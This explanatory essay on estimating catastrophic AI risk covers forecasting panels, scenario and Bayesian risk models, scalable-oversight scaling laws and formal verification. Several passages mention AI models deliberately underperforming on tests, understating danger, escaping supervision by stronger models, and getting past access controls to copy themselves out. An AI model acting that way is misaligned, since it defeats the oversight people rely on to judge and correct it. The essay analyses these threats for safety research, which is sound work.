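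According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds despite the rewards.

The forecasts couldn't be scored until 2100, so the organizers also measured how well participants predicted one another's answers. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because someone can accurately predict colleagues' views of a danger and still misjudge the danger itself.

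In April and May 2023, the institute then brought together a smaller group for far more discussion: 11people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical, most of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project.

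Participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that those answers would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. The groups disagreed less about the next 1,000 years, so part of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become so dangerous. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a former employee of the institute, attributes much of the rest to fundamental differences in worldview. If so, a developer can't expect a few more years of safe operation to produce agreement.

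The institute has since set up a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It started with 339 experts, who make new forecasts every month. In a survey from May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The median estimates for 2100 were 2% and 10%.

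The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. The experts' two answers together imply a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

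That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. The first panel gave about 15% to any AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi panel gave more than 20% to a much larger death toll or the same cost, over a similar period, from dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi experts could also count intangible harms and losses that build up over years, which may account for some of the difference. But a company looking for a reassuring figure and a critic looking for an alarming one could each cite a large panel of qualified people.

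### AI forecasters and their track record

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as a supplement to human forecasts. Its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), shows the median forecast of four leading models, each of which searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. At launch, the models' forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

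The forecast for the first 12 months, which a developer might like to quote, is a best estimate of 1 in 10,000. The models' forecasts differed considerably over longer periods, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. All four models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose technology they were assessing. A misaligned model might have a reason to understate the danger.

AI models have become good forecasters. In July 2026, the institute found that one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, after doubting a year earlier that they could compete.

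Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

These results show that the best people and machines can research a question, weigh the evidence and give sensible probabilities for events in the next few months. That is a good reason to prefer such a forecaster's 20% to a stranger's. But the contests provide little evidence of how well they can forecast rare events decades away. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers it an open problem how much the machines' skill declines on less traditional kinds of question.

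Human superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics, but it did not carry over to AI, which is one reason to doubt their forecasts of AI risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

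This matters for risk estimates because the expert panel's figure for 2030 was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who underestimates the speed of progress will put too much weight on the lower figure. The superforecasters' error weakens the argument that their low risk estimates deserve more trust because of their track record. It doesn't prove those estimates wrong, since a person could misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that society will cope with it.

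### The dispute over Hubinger's estimate

Individual researchers also publish estimates, and one such estimate caused an uproar in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He rated the risk from existing models as low but was worried about more capable successors, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

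The figure was not unusual among prominent people in AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites an estimate of 10% to 20% by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. It also points out that people in AI labs may say "10%" to mean that they are deeply uncertain, while almost nobody outside the labs would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people will take a percentage from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate, although nobody has the expertise to make one. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists could at least compare Covid with earlier outbreaks. Gold does not object to researchers warning the public and explaining how things could go wrong, but wants them to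 leave out the percentage.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk notes that individual estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, and doubts that averaging baseless numbers improves them.

Defenders of such estimates reply that people routinely act on probabilities for events that can't be repeated. The essay *How do we make uncertainty usable* gives the example of bankruptcy. A company can't fail hundreds of times to reveal its failure rate, but other people still have to estimate the probability that it will fail. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that phrases such as "moderately likely" are harder to understand than numbers.

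Predicting bankruptcy is a better comparison for predicting extinction than critics allow, but it is easier. Many similar companies have failed, so lenders can check their methods against the results, which nobody can do for extinction. Good calibration on forecasts of 20% or 70% also gives only limited support to estimates of extinction risk, because that record comes from events that sometimes happened.

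A stronger reply is that if a researcher who builds AI thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, declining to say so hides that belief from the people who would bear the risk. Coxon claimed that senior staff were already doing this, expressing fear in private and choosing milder words for the press. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, agrees with the critics that listeners will assume an expert's number comes from a well-understood procedure. But Valentine also thinks that a researcher who refuses to give a number conveys hardly anything. The best of Valentine's alternatives is to state the number and explain that no good model supports it, though journalists may quote only the number.

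The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. Hubinger's estimate is excellent evidence of what a senior researcher believes, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. The public has a legitimate interest in knowing what he believes, particularly if he works at a company that may ask the public to trust it about risk.

The critics' objection that nobody has the expertise to estimate a 10% risk applies equally to an estimate of one in a million. A company can't dismiss the first as guesswork and then support the second with the same kind of judgment. However, Hubinger's estimate covers a decade of future systems, so it doesn't refute a low figure for a current model, and Anthropic can employ Hubinger and officially rate its present risks as low without contradiction.

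### Why judgment can't establish one in a million

The existing estimates do not support a consensus on a very small number. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, roughly 15 times one in a million. The expert panel's estimate of 0.08% by 2030, which assumes slow progress, averages roughly 1 in 5,600 a year. Both figures cover AI from every developer, so the risk from any one model would be smaller. But they also concern disasters much larger, and so less likely, than the smallest that California's law covers.

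Even if a future panel agreed on one in a million, nobody could tell from its members' forecasting records whether to believe them. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 gets a Brier score of 0.00000001 and a forecast of 1 in a million gets 0.000000000001, a difference too small for any contest to separate the two forecasters. By the rule of three, supporting the lower figure would take about 3 million comparable forecasts at that level with no events. By the same rule, a contest with 300 questions can't support a bound below 1%.

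Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to check a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, doesn't work for extinction. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses, which are observable and may be informative about larger ones. The expert panel, for example, expects annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. This forecast can be checked in 2031. A good result would increase confidence in the panel's cybercrime forecasts, but extending that confidence to its forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity would require an extrapolation that nobody has tested.

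The choice of experts also affects the answer. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined by nominating themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A developer that recruited its own panel could easily introduce the opposite bias, perhaps without meaning to, by inviting people who know its safeguards well because they helped build them.

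Small changes in wording can alter what a number means. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the Forecasting Research Institute later described this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Shendruk's article gives the deadline for Hubinger's estimate as 2030, about six years too early. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct a report on its own panel because of how it had framed a question, which readers discussed under its *Introducing LEAP*.

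Unstated conditions cause similar confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, objects in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that a single probability of doom doesn't show what the person giving it expects people to do about the danger. Two people might both say 10%, one assuming that governments will step in and the other assuming they won't.

People also handle tiny probabilities badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. Most people have some sense of the difference between 10% and 50%, but hardly any of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

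Survey design can prevent experts from reporting very small probabilities. An expert who divides 100 points among five levels of harm, using whole points, cannot report a probability of catastrophe between zero and 1%. If 99 experts choose zero and one chooses 1%, the mean is 1 in 10,000. For the mean of 100 estimates to be one in a million, no expert could give a figure above 1 in 10,000. It would be reckless to call the median a bound, because it could be one in a million even if 49 of the 100 experts thought catastrophe was likely.

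Expert judgment is therefore more useful for challenging a very low bound than for establishing one. If well-informed people with no stake in the outcome put a risk at 1%, a developer that claims one in a million should explain why they are wrong. Even if they all agree with the developer, outsiders still need to know why. Experts can give more useful answers to narrower questions, such as how often a certain kind of attacker fails at a certain step, because some will have seen such failures.

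## Scenario models that calculate a probability

A scenario risk model splits a path to harm into steps, each narrow enough for experts to estimate, and combines their estimates into one figure, much as nuclear engineers do with fault trees. SaferAI, the organization behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, has developed one of the most detailed versions for AI.

### From a scenario to a number

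*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying together how often someone tries to cause the harm, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Each model is built in six steps.

They first choose a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their example lists for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations, so they discard the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents the rest. They then split the scenario into quantities an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.

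The third step is to estimate all these quantities for a world without AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports. An expert then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that experts can catch at least some bad inputs, though a test with one reviewer is weak evidence.

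To estimate the effect of AI, the team next picks a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and ranks its tasks by difficulty. Experts then consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimate how likely an attacker is to get through a given stage with full access to a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. These estimates give a rough curve from test scores to risk. The developer of a new model can then run the benchmark and read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

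The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer turns these answers into a probability distribution for each quantity, draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so that a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's. The team hopes to use the resulting range of totals to make statements such as "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

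### How the uncertainty multiplies

Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a year, and that each attempt has to pass four stages with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The expected number of successes is

20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.006 a year,

or about one every 167 years. Now suppose that each of the four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size combine to √4, or 2, times the size of one, so the total is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. The range runs from about 0.0007 to 0.054 successes a year.

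If all four errors are in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. The expected number of successes could then be as high as 0.49 a year, or roughly a 39% chance of at least one. The central estimate of 0.006 is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which case applies.

Correlated errors also raise the average. Suppose the factor of 3 marks a 95% range and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The average over all the possibilities is then about twice the central estimate if the errors are independent, but about ten times the central estimate if they move together, because the few cases in which every stage is easier than expected contribute most of the successes.

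### What the cyber models found

The SaferAI team first tried linking benchmarks to risk on a single stage of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating malicious software. The experts then estimated the group's chance with a model that could solve certain tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. They considered five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

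Those figures come from only five experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest puzzle, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that solving tidy puzzles is weak evidence of how useful a model would be in messy real operations.

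Both groups had the same information about what the model could do, so a more precise test score would not have resolved their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and that researchers should measure the stages of an attack more directly. The disagreement matters more in a full model, because if two groups differed this much at each of four stages, their totals would differ by a factor of about ten.

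*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured risk as the expected financial loss per year. The team approached 43 human experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human reviewed its answers.

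In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the team used. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mostly by adding attackers, and in others mostly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' average lay above the middle half of their distribution, which means a minority of very high estimates pulled it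 up. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, so their results may well be too low.

AI unexpectedly appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed many of the highest values and so lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the method rather than from AI.

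A spying campaign reported soon afterward gives another reason to doubt the espionage result. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. This suggests that AI was already helping some state hackers more than it hindered them, though one campaign can't refute an estimate of average losses.

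Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the results for the hypothetical stronger model may now be closer to the truth.

Even if these figures were accurate, they would not bound catastrophic risk, because many small attacks and a small chance of a huge one can produce the same expected loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts estimated averages, that people find it hard to judge extreme outcomes intuitively, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a given size.

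### Why not ask about the outcome directly?

Experts supply most of the numbers in these models, so asking them directly about the final outcome might work just as well. The SaferAI team partly accepts this objection. An expert estimating whether a state hacking team will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such attempts succeed, including by unusual routes. Splitting the question forces the modelers to name the routes, and they will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks when estimating each step, so that their combined answer doesn't describe any possible attack. For these reasons, Murray and colleagues do not split a stage when they have data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

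They still favor splitting in most cases. A narrow question is easier to answer and easier to match with a benchmark. The separate estimates also show which stage holds attackers back, where a safeguard would help most and what the experts disagree about. Errors in a numerical model can also be informative. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its makers know they have to revise it.

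These are good reasons to build a model, but most of them would hold even if the probability it calculates were no more accurate than a direct estimate. To find out which is more accurate, researchers could collect both kinds of estimate in advance and compare them with later losses. They could do this for ransomware within a few years. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to assume that whichever method was more accurate for ransomware would also be more accurate for the catastrophe.

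### Networks of causes

The worked example showed that errors in the same direction can distort the result far more than independent errors. A Bayesian network can represent one source of such errors, a common cause. The network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain fact and each arrow for an influence. An accompanying table gives the probability of each fact for every combination of its causes.

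Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that its testers missed. If it does, an attacker passes each of four stages with a probability of 50%, and otherwise with a probability of 5%. The average probability for each stage is then 9.5%. Multiplying four of these gives about 1 in 12,000, which appears to satisfy a bound of 1 in 10,000. But the attacker benefits from the ability at every stage or at none, so the correct calculation is

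0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0063,

or about 1 in 160. Treating the stages as independent would understate the risk by a factor of 77.

A network can also take account of new evidence. In this example, observing an attacker pass the first stage raises the probability that the model has the hidden ability from 10% to 53%. It also raises the estimates for the other three stages.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI creates an intolerable cyber risk. The networks would combine benchmark results, attack reports and expert judgment, and the estimate would be revised as evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. SaferAI's models are simpler Bayesian networks that follow one attack at a time, with each stage depending only on the previous stage and a benchmark score. Jackson and colleagues' networks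 would cover the wider system, including the defenders.

The extra detail requires more estimates. For a fact with ten yes-or-no causes, someone has to estimate 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

The most important common cause may be the quality of the tests. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the test scores will be too low. They expect the probability of this failure to outweigh any other input once modelers include it. Their own risk models leave it out and assume that the test results are accurate.

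### Imagined disasters and insurers' estimates

A network can only connect causes that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to think of more. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The aim is to keep moving disasters from the third group into the second.

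Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise from American terrorism insurance, in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed fictional attack. One scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Under the proposal, one team would write similar stories about AI, with specific people, places and events. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. The organizers would publish both the story and the estimates, then begin again with a new story. The writers and underwriters would work independently, so that writers could not make the scenarios they favor look more likely.

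For each scenario, the expected annual loss is the estimated frequency multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters expect a $100 billion disaster once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If an analyst who relies on past events had a 30% chance of noticing this danger unprompted, that analyst would underestimate the expected loss by 70% on average, or $70 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues use this kind of calculation to argue that organized speculation improves on looking only at history. They also expect such speculation to calm exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen.

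The argument assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Insurers can check this for car crashes and storms, but nobody can check it for disasters that have only been imagined. A vivid scenario might also lead underwriters to overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues say their estimate excludes disasters that nobody has imagined, and warn that analysts who speculate a lot may become too confident that they have missed little.

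If many new scenarios added almost nothing to the total probability, that would mainly show that the writers had run out of ideas. It would also be some evidence that the list covered most of the risk, but ten teams with similar backgrounds could all run out of ideas at the same point.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, must calculate the probability of a much larger event, losing control of that AI. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist linked to an estimate of the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would find the will to set global safety rules.

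With Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, Tegmark also published a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). It concerns one plan for controlling superintelligence, in which a weaker AI model that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. The paper treats this as a contest and gives each side an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the stronger model is ahead by d points, the supervisor wins with probability

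1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A supervisor that is 400 points behind therefore wins 1 time in 11.

The calculation assumes that a model's skill at supervising, or at escaping supervision, rises in a straight line with its general ability, between a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fitted these lines to language models' results in four games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in code. They then considered a chain of supervision in which each model that passes becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one.

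Adding links to the chain narrows the ability gap at each link but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that being able to set the rules gives the supervisor a 400-point advantage. Supervising a model with 400 points more general ability would then succeed 50% of the time. With two links of 200 points, each link would succeed 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With four links of 100 points, each link would succeed 85% of the time, but the whole chain only 52%.

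For a model 400 points more capable than the first supervisor, the best chain succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three. Tegmark told the *Guardian* that he had calculated a 90% probability of an existential threat, which is close to the failure rate in those three games.

That 90% applies only if someone builds an AI with such a lead and relies on this plan to control it. The games also have to resemble real supervision, and the fitted lines have to hold for models far stronger than those the researchers tested. Failed supervision has to lead to a loss of control, with no other safeguard to prevent it. The chance of failure ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game alone, and a larger lead would raise it further. The calculation is therefore a reason to distrust this plan, not an estimate of the probability that humanity will lose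 control of AI. A company that intends to use the plan should explain which assumption is wrong.

A very low figure would be hard to reach. Under the same formula, the supervisor would need an advantage of about 1,600 points to reduce the chance of failure in a single contest to 1 in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take about 30,000 contests without a failure, by the rule of three, and the result would still apply only to the game.

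### Testing the whole approach

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe what the field can't yet do. Its authors include people who worked on SaferAI's cyber models and on the Bayesian networks, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

One problem is that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Correcting this is laborious because it requires estimating correlations between pairs of inputs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Each correlation is also uncertain, and the workshop paper warns that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of the correction.

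Attackers and defenders also adapt, but most risk models describe a single moment. Suppose a new safeguard halves an attacker's chance of passing one stage. The model will show the risk falling by half, but if attackers respond by trying twice as often, the actual risk won't fall. The SaferAI cyber models leave out improvements in defense and assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, both of which could make their estimates too high.

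AI can also change who is able to attack. SaferAI's team dropped scenarios that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. But according to Jackson and colleagues, in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month. That case did not involve critical infrastructure, but it shows that assumptions about what unskilled attackers can do may quickly go out of date.

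Validating a risk model is even harder because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check it against. Researchers can test parts of the model, for example by comparing the experts' predictions with the results of a trial in which some novices attempt a task with AI and others without it. They can also vary each input to see how much the total changes. These checks can expose a bad estimate or an unstable model, but they can't show that the model includes every important path to disaster.

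The workshop paper recommends building several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. If all the models rank one safeguard above another, a developer can reasonably act on that ranking even when their estimates of the total risk differ. Agreement on the total would be more reassuring than a single estimate, but models that omit the same scenario can agree on a total that is too low.

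### Why a sum of scenarios is not an upper bound

Suppose a developer lists nine ways in which its model could cause a catastrophe and shows that each has a probability below 1 in 100,000 a year. The chance that at least one of them happens is then below 9 in 100,000. This holds even if the scenarios overlap or are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The developer might then announce that the total risk is below 1 in 10,000.

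The announcement would be justified only if everything missing from the list had a combined probability below 1 in 100,000. In general,

total risk ≤ bound on listed scenarios + bound on unlisted scenarios,

and without a figure for the last term there is no upper bound on the total. If the unlisted scenarios have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, the true risk is at least ten times the announced limit, however carefully the developer studied the other nine. Reducing the nine to zero would hardly change it.

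Bayesian networks standardly represent this missing quantity with a "leak" term, the probability that an outcome occurs through a cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every path. This is reasonable for a model that compares safeguards, but in a claim about total risk it would amount to assuming that the model includes every cause.

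The workshop paper says that many current methods may give only lower bounds on total risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. The results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the covered scenarios are not too high. The paper adds that a lower bound can be enough to decide which danger to tackle first, but deciding whether a model is safe enough requires an upper bound.

If the developer is 95% confident in each of the nine bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 45%. To be 95% confident in all nine without assuming anything about how their errors are related, it would need about 99.4% confidence in each. The bound on unlisted scenarios would need similar support, but experts have the least evidence for that bound.

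A developer could bound the probability of some scenarios it has not listed by finding a step they all require. If every biological attack of a certain kind requires a material that only a few laboratories hold, an upper bound on the probability that an attacker obtains the material is also an upper bound on the probability of such an attack, even if the attacker follows a plan that nobody has thought of. The developer would still have to show that every such attack needs the material, and the bound would apply to only one kind of catastrophe.

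## What mathematical proof could guarantee

Some unavoidable steps on a path to disaster involve software. A misaligned model, for example, has to get past its developer's access controls to copy itself to outside computers over the internet. A proof that no sequence of commands can get past those controls would rule out every plan that depends on doing so, including plans nobody has imagined. Formal verification aims to supply such proofs. An engineer writes a precise specification of what a system must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the system meets it.

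### A small proof and its gaps

A proof can show that a program meets its specification on infinitely many inputs, which nobody could test one by one. For example, a program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The specification is that the result must never be negative. If x is below zero, −x is above zero. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which isn't negative. Every whole number falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers them all.

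The program can still fail on a real computer. Software often stores whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold only the numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The positive version of the lowest number doesn't fit, and in many programming languages the program would return the same negative number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding this fault. The proof doesn't rule it out because it applies to ideal whole numbers, which have no size limit. An engineer who modeled 32-bit numbers would discover the fault while trying to complete the proof.

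The specification is also too weak, since a program that always returned 0 would meet it. The engineer would have to add that the result must equal either x or −x. Much larger proofs can go wrong in the same ways. The real system may differ from its mathematical description, or the specification may leave out something people wanted.

### What engineers have verified

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and devices. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. The method has also worked outside the laboratory. From 2012 to 2017, a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built verified flight-control software, including some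 for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large neural network, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers rather than from instructions an engineer can read. Researchers can prove limited properties of small networks, usually local robustness, which means that no slight change to a particular input will change the network's answer.

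One method tracks the range of every number inside the network. If part of the network calculates 2a − b, with a between 0.5 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the result must lie between 0.8 and 1.1. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a guaranteed range for the final answer. But the simplest version treats a and b as independent, so the ranges become wider than necessary at each layer and may be too wide to prove anything. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an online survey, puts the limit at about a million neurons, and only in specialized cases.

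Proving local robustness is also far from proving safety. A proof can show that slight changes to one photograph of a stop sign won't change a network's answer, but that proof doesn't cover a stop sign half hidden by snow. For chatbots, nobody has a formula that separates answers that would help a terrorist from answers that wouldn't.

Max Tegmark described another approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers used an automated tool to convert the method a network had learned for adding numbers into ordinary code. They then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. A frontier model's knowledge of biology or persuasion may not be reducible to a short program.

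### The guaranteed-safe proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

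Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and the reservoir has room for another 10 million cubic meters of water. The world model allows any inflow up to 3 million cubic meters a day. The specification is that the reservoir must not overflow in the coming week. The AI proposes to release 2 million a day. At worst the reservoir then gains 1 million a day, or 7 million over the week, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposed to release only 1 million a day, the gain could reach 14 million, so the verifier would reject it.

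The proposal's main attraction is that the engineers don't have to understand how the AI chose its plan, or even trust the AI, because they check only the plan. Even a misaligned AI that behaved well only during tests could use the gates only in ways the verifier approved.

The guarantee can also be an upper bound on a probability. If the world model includes a 1 in 100,000 chance each week that the inflow exceeds 3 million a day, the verifier can prove that the weekly chance of an overflow is at most 1 in 100,000, provided that the model is right.

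Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10. The lower levels include standard tests and automated searches for failures. At level 6, a search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, which doesn't help a developer with a deadline. Level 8 adds a way to calculate how much the search has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

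"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers, world models and specifications on separate scales, and a high grade on one can't make up for a low grade on another. A level 9 verifier paired with a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, would produce a rigorous proof about a simulation that might be wrong.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

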